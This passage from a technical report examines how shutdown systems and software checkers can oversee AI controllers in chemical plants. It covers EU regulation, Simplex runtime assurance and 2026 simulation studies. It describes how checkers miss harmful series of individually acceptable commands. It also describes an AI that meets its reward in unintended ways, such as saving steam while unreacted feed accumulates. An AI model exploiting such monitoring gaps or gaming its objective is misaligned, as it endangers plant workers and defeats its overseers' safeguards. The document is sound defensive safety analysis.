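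A neural network would also be hard to fit into the IEC 61511 life cycle. A reviewer can check a rule such as "close the valves at 14 bar" against the safety requirements specification, but a neural network contains no such rule to check. The CISA guidance calls it an open question whether tools that explain AI decisions are good enough for industrial use. Retraining the model would also count as a modification, so engineers would have to repeat much of the validation each time. Retraining would be hard to avoid because, according to the CISA guidance, AI models can become less accurate as a production process changes.

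A smaller role is easier to justify. A model could analyze records of partial-stroke tests and warn technicians that one of the reactor's shutdown valves is starting to stick, while the logic solver still controls when the reactor trips. If the model missed the warning signs, the plant would still have its usual proof tests, provided nobody had lengthened the test interval because of the model.

### European law

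The European Union has two laws that affect AI in safety equipment, and it changed the relationship between them in July 2026.

The Machinery Regulation of 2023 sets safety requirements for machines and their safety components. According to the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, it also covers software that works as a safety component. An independent body must assess any safety component with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning before the manufacturer can sell it. The law therefore permits machine learning in a safety function, but on stricter terms. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes.

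The AI Act of 2024 applies to AI in general and puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including many safety components. A manufacturer of an AI safety device for a compressor might have had to satisfy both this Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends both laws, removes most of this overlap by moving machinery to a different section of an annex to the AI Act. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI then no longer apply directly to machinery, and a manufacturer should in principle need only one assessment. Requirements for AI in machines will instead come through machinery law.

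The Omnibus also postponed the duties for other high-risk systems and narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the term is meant to include only AI that is likely to have a negative impact. An AI that merely saves steam would have a good case for staying outside the definition, whereas one that decides whether to trip a plant would not. The Parliament's summary, Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* supply most of the dates:

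| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | Manufacturers must comply with the Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI safety components in regulated products; the narrower definition |

Manufacturers will have to do some of this work without detailed standards. In May 2026, before the Omnibus became law, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised them to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear. Harmonised standards are recognised by the EU, and a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The firm also advised manufacturers to take account of the latest science and technology to avoid liability.

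The type of equipment can determine which law applies. The reactor's stirrer is a machine, but the reactor's pressure trip protects a vessel, and the EU regulates pressure equipment under a separate law. The AI Act originally listed the machinery and pressure equipment laws in the same section, and the Omnibus moved only the machinery law out. A company that put AI into the 14 bar trip would probably face the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2028, while the maker of an AI-based trip for the stirrer motor would deal mainly with machinery law. If the AI only adjusts the feed and a conventional trip remains responsible for safety, the company has a much better argument that neither set of rules on AI safety components applies.

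## Can a software checker on the AI's commands replace a separate shutdown system?

A company that lets an AI control a plant can add a runtime checker, software that accepts or rejects each of the AI's commands before it reaches the plant. On the reactor, the checker might reject any command that it predicts would push the pressure above 13 bar. A good checker would prevent some of the situations in which the trip has to act. It can't replace the trip, because it usually depends on the same measurements as the AI and can do little about a failure that doesn't start with a command. Three studies from 2026 give some evidence on such checkers, but none used a real plant.

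### The Simplex architecture

Engineers were putting simple, trusted programs in charge of complicated ones long before they used AI to control plants. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a general way to do this, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation for a committee that Sha chaired, summarises it as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, to get the features of the first with the safety of the second. Simplex belongs to a wider group of methods called runtime assurance, which supervise an untrusted controller while it runs. Bak (2009), in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, justifies Simplex on the grounds that formally verifying all the control software is often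 impractical.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to prove correct. They run the fast program, but a small verified program lets it only rearrange the items, not add, delete or change any. The small program then checks whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts them instead. The final list is correct whatever mistakes the fast program makes.

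Control is harder than sorting, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's checker therefore tests only whether the simple controller could still keep the plant stable after the command. If it might not, the checker rejects the command. Otherwise it allows the command, even if a better one exists. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

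On the reactor, an AI might control the feed valve while a simple fallback controller stands ready to close it and turn the cooling up to full. The checker has to switch to the fallback early enough to keep the pressure below the trip point of 14 bar. Suppose the checker reads the pressure every 10 seconds, the fallback needs 30 seconds to stop a rise, and the pressure can rise by up to 2 bar a minute. The pressure could then rise by about 1.3 bar before the fallback stops it, so the checker has to switch at about 12.6 bar. If it switched at 13.5 bar, the pressure could still reach 14 bar and trigger the trip.

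Unlike a trip, the fallback keeps the plant running, so operators avoid a restart and its risks. But somebody has to build the fallback and show that it works. A plant that adopted AI because conventional controllers did the job badly, as ENEOS Materials did, may not have a suitable fallback.

Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify: faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs on time, and it works correctly despite the faults it is meant to handle. The first is hard to achieve with ordinary software. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, point out that a verified fallback program is still vulnerable to errors in the operating system and processor beneath it. They therefore design the hardware and software together. Sha similarly describes putting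 the simple controller on a chip whose circuits engineers configure for one task, so that operating-system faults can't affect it. If the reactor's AI and checker ran on the same computer and that computer froze, the feed valve would stay where it was and nothing would trigger the fallback.

Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026), in *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, tested the idea on a 6,000 kg robot with a learned controller and a conventional recovery controller. Every 50 milliseconds, a supervisor checked whether the learned controller was making progress. If it wasn't, the recovery controller took over and returned control only after making up more than the lost progress. In 24 trials on asphalt and soft terrain, the recovery controller took over eight times and returned control successfully each time.

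Shahna and colleagues also prove that such a robot will reach its goal after a limited number of switches. The proof assumes exact knowledge of the robot's state and a valid model of its motion, and they don't claim to have shown that the real robot meets these conditions. Their supervisor detects a bad action only after the robot has carried it out, so the robot must be able to recover from any single bad step.

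### A language model in charge of a simulated chemical plant

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026), by a researcher at the Saudi chemical company SABIC, is the most detailed test of an AI with a checker on a chemical process. It uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a common simulation of a plant with a reactor, a separator and a product stripper. The process is unstable without control. Interlocks in the simulation shut the plant down if the reactor's pressure or temperature gets too high, or the liquid level in any of three vessels goes out of range.

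Ordinary feedback controllers moved the valves throughout. A language model supervised them, and the system consulted it when a new alarm sounded and at regular two-hour checks. Each time, the model received a summary of the measurements, their trends and the distance to each limit. It returned a diagnosis and one action, which could be:

- a change to one of nine set points
- switching on one of two control functions that engineers had prepared in advance
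- one of four prepared procedures, such as a staged production cut
- no action
- an orderly shutdown

The model could not move a valve directly. The checker tested each proposed action against fixed limits on the size and frequency of changes, and for most actions it also simulated the next six hours with and without the action. It rejected an action if the simulation predicted a trip that doing nothing would avoid or clearly delay, or if the action cut too far into the pressure or temperature margin. After a rejection, the model could revise its proposal once.

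Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios, each with three different patterns of measurement noise, for up to 48 simulated hours. Five scenarios needed no intervention. In five others, a disturbance always drove the plant to a high-pressure trip under basic control. The last three changed the product grade by more than basic control could follow. This made 39 episodes for each configuration:

| Configuration | Trips in 39 episodes |
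|---|---|
| Basic control alone | 15 |
| Basic control with the prepared functions switched on | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort (the main model) | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 |

The AI-supervised configurations had three trips in 156 episodes, and the main model prevented all 15 trips that occurred under basic control. This is a good result for a model with no training on the plant.

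Alhazmi's results don't show that the task needed a language model. The prepared control functions did equally well when left on throughout. A fixed table of rules, given the same summary, actions and checker, also matched the main model's record of staying within the limits. The language model was much better at diagnosis, identifying the cause in all 15 episodes that tripped basic control, compared with two for the rule table. But Alhazmi counted a diagnosis as correct if any of the model's attempts during an episode was right. The prepared functions could solve all the dangerous scenarios, and Alhazmi notes that situations without such a solution would be a harder test.

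### What happened without the checker

Alhazmi then repeated the main model's 39 episodes without the simulated forecast, and again with no checks at all. Neither change caused a trip. In the original run, the forecast had never rejected an action. The fixed limits had rejected three, all at or only slightly beyond a limit, and the plant stayed safe when the model carried out those actions.

This suggests that the main model's good record came from its own decisions and the restricted list of actions, which stayed in place without the checker. The result provides almost no evidence on whether the checker would stop a dangerous command, because the main model never proposed one. The fixed limits rejected 10, 13 and 27 proposals in the other configurations, but Alhazmi didn't rerun those without the checker, so nobody knows how many of the rejections prevented a trip.

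The three episodes that did end in a trip are more informative. In every one, the checker had accepted all the actions that the AI carried out:

- At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 blamed a sticking valve when the real problem was the mix of reactants. It kept adjusting set points while liquid accumulated in the stripper, which reached its high-level limit after 11.6 hours.
- GLM-5.2 responded to a disturbance that basic control would have handled on its own. Its interventions drained the stripper, and the plant tripped after 16.5 hours.
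- In another episode, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the problem correctly, switched on the right function, then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that hadn't happened. The corrections that followed overfilled the stripper.

The checker evaluated one action at a time, but at least two of these trips developed through a series of actions that were each acceptable. The same could happen on the reactor, where several small feed increases might each keep the predicted pressure below 13 bar for the next hour while unreacted material accumulates in the vessel. Alhazmi suggests checking the whole course of events instead of single actions. That would help if the forecast extends far enough ahead, but it would also make the checker more complicated and harder to verify.

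The study counts a trip as a failure for the AI, but in a real plant the same trip would mean that the shutdown system had worked, because it would have stopped the process after both the AI and the checker made a mistake. Alhazmi does not claim a safety integrity level for the AI or its checker, and describes a design that keeps the SIS in place.

### The shared simulator and the missing sensor faults

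Alhazmi calls the checker an independent protection layer, but that description would be hard to defend under IEC 61511 because the checker and the AI shared a simulator. The AI could try out an action in the simulator before proposing it, and the checker used the same simulator to decide whether to accept it. An error in the simulator may therefore lead the AI to propose a bad action and the checker to accept it.

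The simulator represented the plant in its normal condition and was not given the real disturbance as an input. It inferred disturbances from the measurements and assumed they would stay the same. Alhazmi acknowledges that a checker using such a forecast can approve an action that later contributes to a trip, and reports that this happened in the failures that developed slowly. On the reactor, a simulator that omits a side reaction would give both the AI and the checker wrong predictions, whereas the trip at 14 bar doesn't need a prediction.

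Alhazmi also didn't simulate any faulty sensors or valves, so the study leaves out the fault that started the example accident on the reactor and the one that kept three alarms from sounding at Buncefield. The AI received noisy measurements, but the simulated interlocks read the plant's true state, which no real interlock can do.

Suppose the reactor's control transmitter shows 9.8 bar when the pressure is really 12.5. The AI proposes a feed increase that would raise the pressure by 2 bar. The checker predicts 11.8 bar, which is below its limit of 13, and accepts the command. The real pressure rises toward 14.5 bar, but the trip has its own transmitter and stops the feed at 14 bar.

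An AI might notice a faulty sensor by comparing its readings with other measurements. The summary in Alhazmi's system included such comparisons, and "sensor fault" was one of the diagnoses the model could choose. This ability could be an advantage over a simple controller, but someone would have to test it with sensors that stick or drift.

### How much a failure-free trial proves

In the 15 episodes that tripped basic control, the AI acted roughly as a protection layer. We can therefore ask what failure probability is compatible with 15 successes. Let p be the chance of failure in one episode. If the episodes are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

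p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 episodes, p is 0.18. A real failure rate of 18% would still produce 15 successes in a row one time in twenty. The matching risk reduction factor is 5.5, which is too low for SIL 1. The robot's eight recoveries support even less:

| Demands without a failure | Highest plausible failure probability | Risk reduction factor supported |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 3.2 |
| 15 | 18% | 5.5 |
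| 29 | 10% | 10 |
| 299 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

These are limits on what the tests can show, so the system's true failure probability could be far lower than 18%.

The formula also assumes that the episodes are random draws from the situations the plant will face, but Alhazmi selected five scenarios in which basic control always failed and the prepared functions always succeeded. The three runs of each scenario differed only in measurement noise. If the scenario alone decided the outcome, there would be only five independent tests, and the limit would rise by a factor of 2.2, to 45%. The selection could also make the AI look worse than it would in practice, since some real disturbances would be milder. Correcting for the selection would require knowing how often each kind of disturbance occurs.

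Three trips in all 156 AI-supervised episodes is a rate of about 2%. That rate isn't a probability of failure on demand, because basic control would have avoided a trip in 96 of those episodes on its own.

Running 299 episodes would cost only about $700, based on the main model's average of $2.32 per episode. It would be harder to write 299 realistic and sufficiently different emergencies, including ones in which the sensors are wrong and the simulator doesn't match the plant.

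### A checker on a distillation column

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) shows more clearly what a checker can do when the AI makes serious mistakes. In the paper's simulation, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash set purity targets for the top and bottom products of a distillation column every five minutes, and a conventional controller worked towards them.

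Before each new target took effect, a checker copied the simulated column and ran the copy 30 minutes ahead. It tested the result against nine constraints on purity, liquid levels, flows and valve range. If the forecast violated any of them, the checker blocked the target and kept the last one it had accepted.

The checker greatly reduced one kind of failure. In a test with 20% more feed, the purity moved away from its specification. In six of ten runs without the checker, the model used the disturbed purity as its new target and followed it further from the specification. Rosenthal measured error as the total deviation from the specification over an hour. The worst-case error (the 95th percentile) was 11.46 without the checker and 0.774 with it, a reduction of about 93%. At a second operating point, it fell from 9.48 to 0.604. Another set of ten runs at each point gave similar results.

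However, the checker couldn't detect the start of the drift, because each early proposal was only slightly off the specification and its 30-minute forecast stayed within all nine limits. When the checker did block a proposal, it kept the last accepted target, which had already drifted too. None of the runs Rosenthal examined returned to near the specification within the hour. As in Alhazmi's study, testing one action at a time missed the trend across the series.

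Correcting the AI's instructions worked better than checking its output. Rosenthal added one instruction that removed the ambiguity about the goal, and the failure disappeared from all ten runs. The median error fell from 6.40 to 0.126. With the original instructions and the checker, it was 0.486. The checker would still be useful against mistakes that nobody had thought to rule out.

### Limits in the wrong place

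Rosenthal's larger test of the checker covered 250 runs, including some without the checker for comparison. The checker intervened 590 times, and 534 of those interventions came from a badly placed limit. The upper limit on the top product's purity was 0.99, the same as the specification. After some disturbances, the conventional controller let the purity settle above the specification by less than 0.001. The forecast then exceeded the limit even if the AI had proposed exactly the right target.

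The effects ranged from helpful to absurd:

| Result of the intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced an off-specification target with the specification | 318 |
| Replaced the specification with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, because the checker had no earlier target to keep | 51 |

At one operating point, where the AI had behaved well without a checker, all 50 runs ended at the first proposal. In three of the five tests at the column's normal operating point, the checker blocked 11 of every 12 proposals, so the AI had almost no influence. The error in those tests stayed the same or fell compared with running without the checker, because some of the AI's proposals would have made control worse.

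The count of 318 useful interventions also overstates how well the checker worked. Only 56 of the 590 interventions came from other limits, so the misplaced limit triggered at least 262 of the useful ones. In those cases the checker replaced a poor target, but it would have blocked a good one too.

On the reactor, this would be like setting the checker's limit and the control system's target both at 10 bar. Operators who saw the checker block nearly every command would have a strong reason to bypass it. Rosenthal recommends moving the operating target slightly inside the limit, by an amount based on how far the controller overshoots, but hasn't tested the change.

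Rosenthal's checker also had better information than a real one would. It forecast using an exact copy of the simulated column, including its current state, so the forecast could be wrong only about future changes. A copy of a real column would start from imperfect measurements and use an approximate model. The paper reports that the checker detected 100% of violations, but warns that this follows from its definition of a violation, because the checker's own forecast determined what counted as one.

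The results also support limiting what the AI does. When the column only had to resist disturbances, the conventional controller's worst-case error was about a tenth of the unchecked AI's. The AI did better at bringing the column to specification from unfamiliar conditions. Rosenthal therefore recommends the conventional controller for steady operation and a checked AI only for replanning. This suits the Simplex approach, because the plant would have a working fallback in continuous use.

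### What a checker needs to know

A command that is safe at one moment can be dangerous at another. "Open the feed valve by another 5%" may be fine when the reactor is at 10 bar but a mistake at 13.5 bar. Some proposed safeguards screen only the text of a command, so they don't account for this. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested how a language model judges industrial commands when it doesn't know the state of the machine.

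They wrote 15 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair contained the same command, but the machine was in a different state, so one command should be allowed and the other denied. For example, a request to run a machine at 100 revolutions per minute is acceptable when its light curtain (a safety sensor made of light beams) is clear, but not when something is blocking the beams. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly. Four models judged the pairs with three levels of information:

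| Model | Command only | Command and rules | Command, rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Without the machine state, the two cases in each pair were identical questions, so no model could reliably tell them apart. The few correct pairs came from random variation in the answers. A better model wouldn't help, because it would still get only one of the two right on average, even if it answered at random.

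Ordinary accuracy can hide this problem. Given only the commands, Mistral Small denied everything and was right in 33 of 50 cases, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and was right in 17. A buyer might choose Mistral Small for its 66% accuracy, although neither model could distinguish a safe command from a dangerous one. Mistral Small would also stop the plant from operating, because it would block every command.

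Knowing the state made a correct answer possible but didn't guarantee it. Llama still denied 94% of all the cases. The models were small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. Taukoor and colleagues wrote most of the rules and all the commands themselves, and 15 pairs are too few to estimate how reliable any model is. A simple program that applied the written rules got all 15 pairs right. This was expected because the same rules defined the correct answers, but it suggests that a checker for simple limits doesn't need a language model.

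The study used complete and accurate machine states. A real checker could receive an old or false reading, and the state can change after the check. In Alhazmi's simulation, a decision took three minutes to take effect. At the reactor's fastest rate of 2 bar a minute, the pressure would rise by 6 bar in that time. Taukoor and colleagues therefore call for validated readings, protection against changes between the check and the action, and independent interlocks in the controller.

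### What the checker adds and what it shares with the AI

A checker is worth installing. It can block a bad command long before the pressure reaches 14 bar, without stopping the plant, and it can forecast effects that a fixed limit would detect much later. It can also record why it rejected each command, which would help engineers find mistakes in the AI before they lead to a trip.

But a typical checker shares much more with the AI than the reactor's trip does:

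| | Checker on the AI's commands | Separate trip |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure reading | Usually from the AI's transmitter | From its own transmitter |
| Model of the process | Often the AI's simulator | None, only a fixed limit |
| Computer and network | Often shared with the AI | Separate |
| When it acts | When the AI sends a command | Whenever the pressure passes 14 bar |
| What it can do | Reject a command or replace it | Close two shutdown valves |

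The last two differences matter even if the checker makes no mistakes. If the cooling fails and the AI proposes nothing, the checker has no command to reject. Alhazmi's checker compared each action with doing nothing, so it could stop the AI from making matters worse but couldn't make the AI act. A Simplex monitor that watches the plant continuously would avoid this problem. But if its fallback used the same feed valve as the AI, it couldn't stop the feed when that valve had stuck open.

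The reactor figures show how much this limits the benefit. Suppose the control system loses control of the pressure 0.1 times a year, as before. In the earlier examples, 0.02 of those failures came from the transmitter and 0.03 from a control valve that stuck open. Suppose the other 0.05 are bad commands based on correct readings, and that the checker stops nine out of ten of them. Without a trip, the vessel would exceed its design pressure

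0.05 × 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.055 times a year

The two-valve trip, with its PFD of 0.0058, can be added to the comparison:

| Protection behind the AI | Overpressures a year | One in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Checker only | 0.055 | 18 years |
| Two-valve trip only | 0.0006 | 1,700 years |
| Checker and two-valve trip | 0.0003 | 3,100 years |

Even a perfect checker would only bring the rate down to 0.05 a year, a risk reduction factor of 2. The checker is much more useful in front of the trip, where it nearly halves the number of demands. These inputs are illustrative. A checker would do more on a plant where the AI's own commands caused most of the problems, but it would still leave the 0.05 failures a year that come from the transmitter and the valve. If the checker runs in the control system, IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction that can be claimed for it to a factor of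 10, however well it performs in tests.

Engineers could remove most of these weaknesses by giving the checker its own transmitter and processor and a shutdown valve that the AI can't command, and by letting it act without waiting for a command to check. The checker would then be a second safety function, and they would have to specify, test and maintain it as part of the SIS.

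## Which assumptions behind the shutdown system change when an AI runs the plant?

In the reactor's pressure trip, the logic solver closes two valves when one reading reaches 14 bar. It does not have to diagnose whether a stuck control valve, a tired operator or an AI let in too much feed. This is the best reason to expect that ordinary shutdown systems can protect plants run by AI. Engineers can design the trip without understanding the AI and keep it when a better model comes out.

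*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) relies on this property. In its design, an AI forecasts how leaking hydrogen would spread and gives operators the result, while a conventional logic solver runs the emergency shutdown. The paper puts the AI at level D, the category for AI that can't affect a safety function, and argues that faults in the AI therefore don't affect overall safety. That is right for the shutdown itself, but overall safety also depends on the operators, who might react too late if they trusted a wrong forecast.

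An AI that moves valves belongs at level C of the ISO/IEC technical report instead, because it can change how often the trip has to act (the demand rate). The expected demand rate is one of five assumptions about the rest of the plant that an AI can change. The others are that analysts foresaw the hazards, that the controller stays as they analysed it, that different people built the control and safety systems, and that stopping the process makes it safe.

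### How often the trip has to act

The reactor's two-valve trip has a PFD of 0.0058. With 0.1 demands a year and no other protection, that gives about 0.0006 accidents a year. If a new AI controller lost control of the pressure twice a year, the same trip would give 0.0116 accidents a year, or about one every 86 years.

At two demands a year, the trip would also no longer count as low-demand and would be rated by its dangerous failures per hour. The transmitter contributes 1 dangerous failure per million hours, the logic solver 0.1, common-cause valve failures 0.2 and coincident valve failures about 0.03. The total of 1.33 puts the trip in SIL 1, although the same hardware is SIL 2 on the low-demand scale.

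Multiplying demands by PFD also starts to overstate the accident rate, as in the earlier example of weekly demands. If the plant repairs the trip after an accident, each hidden failure can cause only one. Let F be the trip's dangerous failures a year (0.0116) and D the demands a year. With yearly tests and demands at random times, the accident rate is

F × (1 − (1 − e^(−D)) / D)

The part in the outer brackets is the chance that at least one demand comes between the hidden failure and the next test.

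| Demands a year | Demands × PFD | Accidents a year by the fuller formula | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 3,500 years |
| 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 1,800 years |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 230 years |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 150 years |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.011 | 94 years |

An AI that prevents upsets moves the plant to a higher row in the table. If it halved the demand rate to 0.05 a year, it would also halve the accident rate. The tool at Port Arthur that gave operators time to save a compressor may have had this kind of effect.

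The alarm reduces the damage from a bad controller but doesn't solve the problem. If the operator responds to nine alarms in ten, only 0.2 of the two demands a year reach the trip, and the overpressure rate is

2 × 0.1 × 0.0058 = 0.0012 a year

This is twelve times the company's limit of 0.0001. To meet the limit by improving only the trip, engineers would need a risk reduction factor of 2,000, which is in SIL 3. The design with three transmitters and two valves reached only about 470. Otherwise, the company needs an AI that loses control of the pressure less than 0.17 times a year, or less than once in about six years.

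Nobody can show that in advance from operating experience, since supporting the figure with 95% confidence would take about 17 years without a loss of control. A bad controller is much easier to detect. If losses of control average 0.1 a year, two or more would occur in the same year by chance about once in 200 years. If they average two a year, that would happen in 59% of years. The plant should count alarms at 11 bar as well as trips, because with a good operator only one alarm in ten leads to a trip.

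### Dangerous states inside every limit

Engineers choose trip limits for the accidents they can foresee. Foreseeing them was easier when plants ran at one steady operating point for long periods. *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014) lists frequent changes of the optimal operating point among the features that make modern plants harder to analyse. An AI optimiser may change the operating point all day, and it may choose combinations of settings that no operator has used.

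The AI may also meet its target in a way that nobody intended. The ISO/IEC report gives the example of a camera system rewarded for detecting people, which could learn to follow the same people around and miss critical events elsewhere. If the reactor's AI were rewarded for throughput and low steam use, it could save steam by running the vessel cooler while keeping the feed rate high. The reaction would slow and make less gas, so the pressure might even fall, but unreacted feed would accumulate.

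The danger depends on how far the contents would heat up if all the unreacted feed reacted without cooling:

temperature rise = U × H / (M × c)

U is the mass of unreacted feed, H the heat released per kilogram of feed, M the total mass in the vessel and c its heat capacity. Suppose the vessel holds 10,000 kg with a heat capacity of 2 kJ per kilogram per degree, and the feed releases 400 kJ per kilogram. Then 300 kg of unreacted feed would raise the temperature by 6°C, while 3,000 kg would raise it by 60°C, which could start a violent side reaction. Pressure, temperature and level could all be within their limits in both cases. If the cooling then failed, the trip at 14 bar would shut off the feed, but the 3,000 kg already inside would keep reacting. The methomyl accident at Institute involved the same mechanism, with material entering a vessel that was too cold.

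A new operating point can also make an existing trip too slow. The 14 bar setting is based on pressure rising by no more than 2 bar a minute, which leaves 60 seconds before the vessel reaches its design pressure. If the AI finds a more productive recipe in which an upset raises the pressure by 3 bar a minute, only 40 seconds remain, and the 0.2 bar error in the trip setting takes up 4 of them. A new trip, which needs 22.5 seconds, would still act in time, but after ten years of ageing it would need about 43 seconds and act too late. The calculated PFD would stay at 0.0058, because the formula has no term for how fast the pressure rises.

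The plant could keep the AI within the operating conditions that the hazard analysis covered. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on a draft of the ISO/IEC report, describes a supervisor that restricts an AI to a safe subset of its possible actions. On the reactor, limiting each valve and set point to a range would not be enough, because the amount of unreacted feed depends on the combination of settings and on what happened in the past few hours. The supervisor would have to calculate that amount, or the plant could limit it with the small feed tank that was suggested earlier as a defence against intruders.

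Learning by trial and error needs a stricter limit. The ISO/IEC report warns against letting a system that controls process parameters explore at random while connected to a dangerous process. Yokogawa avoided this danger by training its controllers on simulators.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Nancy Leveson (2026) argues that most safety methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, and safety as preventing those failures or putting barriers between them. In her view, this leaves out a growing number of accidents in which every part works as designed.

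Leveson and Stephanopoulos describe an accident at a batch reactor in England, drawing on a 1982 account by the safety engineer Trevor Kletz. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of water to a condenser that removed heat. Its specification required it to sound an alarm and leave all its outputs unchanged if it detected a fault anywhere in the plant. One day, just after the computer had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water, a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate, as specified. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the air.

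Leveson's alternative, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. Every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the process and updates it from feedback. An accident happens when the controllers together fail to keep the plant within its safety constraints, whether because a part breaks, a controller's model is wrong or nobody thought of a constraint. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on STAMP, analysts identify the losses to prevent, draw the controllers and their feedback, then ask how each control action could become unsafe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA to AI and points out that an AI can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard.

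STPA sorts unsafe actions into four types. For an AI that controls the reactor's feed, cooling and stirrer, they might look like this:

| Type of unsafe action | Example | Would the 14 bar trip prevent the accident? |
|---|---|---|
| The controller omits a necessary action | The AI doesn't increase the cooling after it increases the feed | Yes, if there is little unreacted feed in the vessel |
| The action is harmful in the current state | The AI adds feed while the vessel is too cold | Not once enough feed has accumulated |
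| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The AI starts the feed before the stirrer | Probably not, because the feed may react all at once when mixing starts |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The AI turns off the cooling as soon as the feed stops | No, because the feed valves are already closed |

None of these examples requires a component to fail. Analysts could also find them with older methods, but analysts who start from failures have less reason to look for them.

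Defenders of layered protection could reply that such cases are already covered by the standards, which count a demand whether or not a part has broken and treat a wrong specification as a systematic failure. They could also argue that the English accident supports their approach, because a separate trip that turned the cooling fully on at high temperature would have worked even if no one could explain what the computer was doing. The relief valve did open, so the last layer may have prevented something worse than a release.

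Leveson would answer that somebody has to foresee the need for such a trip, and that all the layers can be lost for a reason outside the fault tree. In the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal, India, the vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts, refrigeration, alarms and monitoring instruments all failed to work when needed. On paper, the chance of all of them being out of action at once was extremely small, but according to Leveson and Stephanopoulos, financial and other pressures had led the company to reduce maintenance, switch off equipment and hire less qualified staff. An audit had noted many of the problems two years earlier.

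The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests, because Leveson describes her approach as an extension of the old one and still wants protection against component failures. Her objection applies most strongly to a company that treats a low PFD as proof of a safe plant, and it is not a reason to remove the trip. STAMP does not replace the reliability calculation, because it defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, not by probability. It can show that the reactor needs a limit on unreacted feed, but not whether it needs one shutdown valve or two. Leveson also says that scientific comparisons of the new and old methods are only beginning. For a plant run by AI, it makes sense to use STPA to look for missing safety functions and layer of protection analysis to decide how reliable each function must be.

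Leveson expects AI in process control to make existing problems worse, especially for operators who supervise automation and become confused about the state of the plant. She offers no data on AI to support this prediction.

### A controller that changes after the hazard analysis

The hazard analysis describes the plant as it is when the engineers finish the analysis. A conventional pressure controller behaves much the same a year later unless somebody changes its settings. But a company may retrain an AI controller every few months, and some AI controllers keep learning while they run.

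The ISO/IEC report would allow continued learning only at level D. At every level where the AI could affect a safety function, including level C, the report assumes that the AI learns offline, during development, because continued learning moves its behaviour away from what engineers tested. A company whose AI learned while controlling the reactor therefore could not cite the report in support.

The guidance may not even fit such controllers. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that it describes AI as a stored model that an algorithm consults, for example to make a prediction. An adaptive controller sends commands to equipment and may also revise itself as it runs. One of Ladkin's examples is a modified NASA F-15 fighter that a neural network helped to control. It had a pilot on board and flew over almost empty desert, so a mistake would have endangered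 few people on the ground. Ladkin's comparison considers only predictions, which ISO/IEC give as one example of an output, so the mismatch may be smaller than he suggests.

Offline retraining avoids learning on the live plant, but it still produces a new controller. In ordinary safety software, engineers usually design protective measures so that they don't interfere with each other and can be tested separately. According to the ISO/IEC report, this doesn't work for a trained model, because data added to correct one risk can change how the model handles others. If engineers retrain the reactor's AI because it responds badly to a cold feed, they need to repeat all the old tests, including those unrelated to cold feed.

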